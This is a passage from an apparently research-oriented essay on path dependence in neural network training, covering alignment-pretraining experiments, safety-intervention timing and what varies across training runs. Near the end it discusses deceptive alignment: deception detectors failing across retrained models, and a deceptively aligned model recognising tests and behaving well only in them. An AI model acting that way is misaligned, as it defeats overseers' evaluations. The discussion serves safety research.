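Two runs can also seem to have different outcomes when one is ahead of the other. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that some abilities of small language models appear suddenly, at random points in training, when the models learn the attention patterns a task needs. Someone comparing two runs at one checkpoint could therefore find a large difference that later disappears.

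Weather and climate differ in a similar way. Small measurement errors make it impossible to forecast the weather on a particular day months ahead, but July in London is reliably warmer than January. A sustained influence, such as more carbon dioxide in the air, can shift the averages even though each day remains unpredictable. The analogy is imperfect because the weather keeps changing, while a finished network keeps whatever objective it happened to learn.

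### Can training be steerable if every run ends in the same place?

One commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* argued that a simple intervention could change where training ends, even if nearly all runs without it end in the same place. The commenter trained a small network on toy data, with a penalty on the size of the weights for only about the first 100 steps. The network learned a different boundary between the classes than it did without the penalty, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps.

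The commenter then imagined a training recipe in which only one run in 10¹⁵ ends differently from the rest. Selecting that outcome takes about 50 bits, since 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵. A million training runs with new seeds would almost certainly not produce it, but the right 100 steps of training might produce it every time.

Another commenter accepted that this was probably possible but would not call it path dependence, because the path makes no difference if all the runs that a recipe actually produces end in the same place. That usage is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether an accident could change the result. It is less helpful for comparing developers, who could easily make different choices about something like a penalty in the first 100 steps.

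Larger experiments show that deliberate changes to the data can have lasting effects. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on about 500 billion tokens of text. For one model, they added artificial documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training data. They asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

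The model without the extra documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with them. The difference was similar (40% against 6%) on questions whose scenarios the documents did not cover. After both models had the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and were given a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, they chose the misaligned action on the first set of questions 34% and 9% of the time, respectively.

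This is good evidence of steerability, but not of high path dependence, because changing the data can change the result even if the order of the data doesn't matter. Timing is more informative about path dependence, and it seemed to matter little here. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only in an extra billion tokens at the very end of pretraining. After the same further training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that saw such documents throughout. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on starting early, even though the early start involved about ten times as many artificial tokens.

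The effects of early training also sometimes reversed later. A model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI at first made misaligned choices 51% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without them. After further training, it was the less misaligned of the two. Each version of the data had only one training run, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing more directly on models with 1.7 billion weights. They added rewritten harmful text, examples of refusals and, in some versions, warning labels, starting at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. They also trained a fourth model only on safe text.

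With ordinary text generation, starting safety measures 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining gave the safest models before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on maths problems, starting at 20% worked best. But when the models used the warning labels to filter their own output, starting at the beginning worked best. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) simplifies these results by summarising them as showing that earlier safety measures make models more robust.

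A later start also meant fewer safety examples, but the number of examples alone can't explain the results, because models that saw more of them were not consistently safer. The repeated measurements appear to come from generating several answers with each model, not from repeating pretraining, so some of the apparent effect of timing could be ordinary variation between runs.

### Low for the loss, higher for representations

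Path dependence may also vary with what researchers measure. Another commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that path dependence is low for the loss but moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours. This fits many of the experiments with repeated runs, including those in which language models reached nearly the same loss but refused different requests.

Some of this path dependence may come from neurons that can no longer change. The post suggests that features learned early can block the gradients that would otherwise replace them, and Mutlu found tentative evidence for something similar. Relu outputs zero for negative inputs, so a neuron whose input is always negative receives no gradient. A variant called leaky relu lets a small part of the negative signal through, so the neuron can still receive a gradient.

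After 50,000 steps of shared training, the difference in representations between paired networks with opposite histories was 0.155 with relu and 0.115 with leaky relu. Prediction disagreement was 2.6% with relu and 1.4% with leaky relu. The difference in representations was smaller with leaky relu in all five pairs, but five pairs are too few for a statistically reliable result.

Some representations also appear to be consistent across runs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports "an astonishing degree of universality" in the large-scale internal structure of models trained with four seeds. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Neel Nanda noted that induction heads form suddenly and at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes. But runs can share their broad structure and differ in the details, and *Embryology* examines only one of the four seeds closely.

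Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar mixture in language models. During training, the predictions of different runs converged for common words but not for rare ones, so a single level of path dependence would not describe the whole model well.

RobertKirk, another commenter, doubted that one answer could hold for all of machine learning and suggested asking about each training process separately. Evhub agreed, adding that developers might deliberately make a process more or less path-dependent. RobertKirk also pointed out that low path dependence is much harder to prove than high path dependence, because a single input can show that two runs differ, but showing that they are equivalent requires evidence about practically all inputs.

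### Three possibilities for learned objectives

Three possibilities matter most for learned objectives. All runs might learn the same objective. Each run might learn one of several objectives by chance, with stable odds. Or all runs might learn the same objective but represent it differently inside the network.

| If the objective is | Behavioural tests of one model | Studying one model's internals | Retraining to remove a bad objective |
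|---|---|---|---|
| The same in every run | Apply to the next model | May apply to the next model | Fails unless the recipe changes |
| Drawn by chance | Apply only to that model and its copies | Applies only to that model and its copies | May work |
| The same, with different internals | Apply to the next model | May not apply to the next model | Fails unless the recipe changes |

If every run of a training recipe learns the same objective, a bad objective would be in every model the recipe produces. Comparing runs would not reveal the problem, because they would all share it.

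If chance determines which objective a model learns, each retraining is an independent draw. With a 70% chance of a good objective each time, the chance that ten models in a row all learn one is about 3%. With a 99% chance, it is about 90%. One model with a good objective is little evidence about these odds. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before testing that model, the chance that the next one also learns a good objective is two in three.

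With stable odds, however, a developer could train several models, discard the bad ones and release copies of a good one, which would all have the same objective. Unlike a lucky accuracy score, an objective that persists would carry over to new data. This works only if the developer can tell a good objective from a bad one by testing.

If runs share an objective but differ internally, behavioural tests still apply to the next model, though some safety tools may not. For example, a detector that recognises deception from one model's activations might fail on another model that represents the same information differently. Developers would then have to rebuild and recheck the detector after each retraining. The models might also respond differently to further training, so their objectives could diverge later.

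Behaviour alone may not reveal which possibility is true. Even tests in which different objectives should lead to different actions may fail, because a deceptively aligned model would try to recognise such tests and behave well in them.
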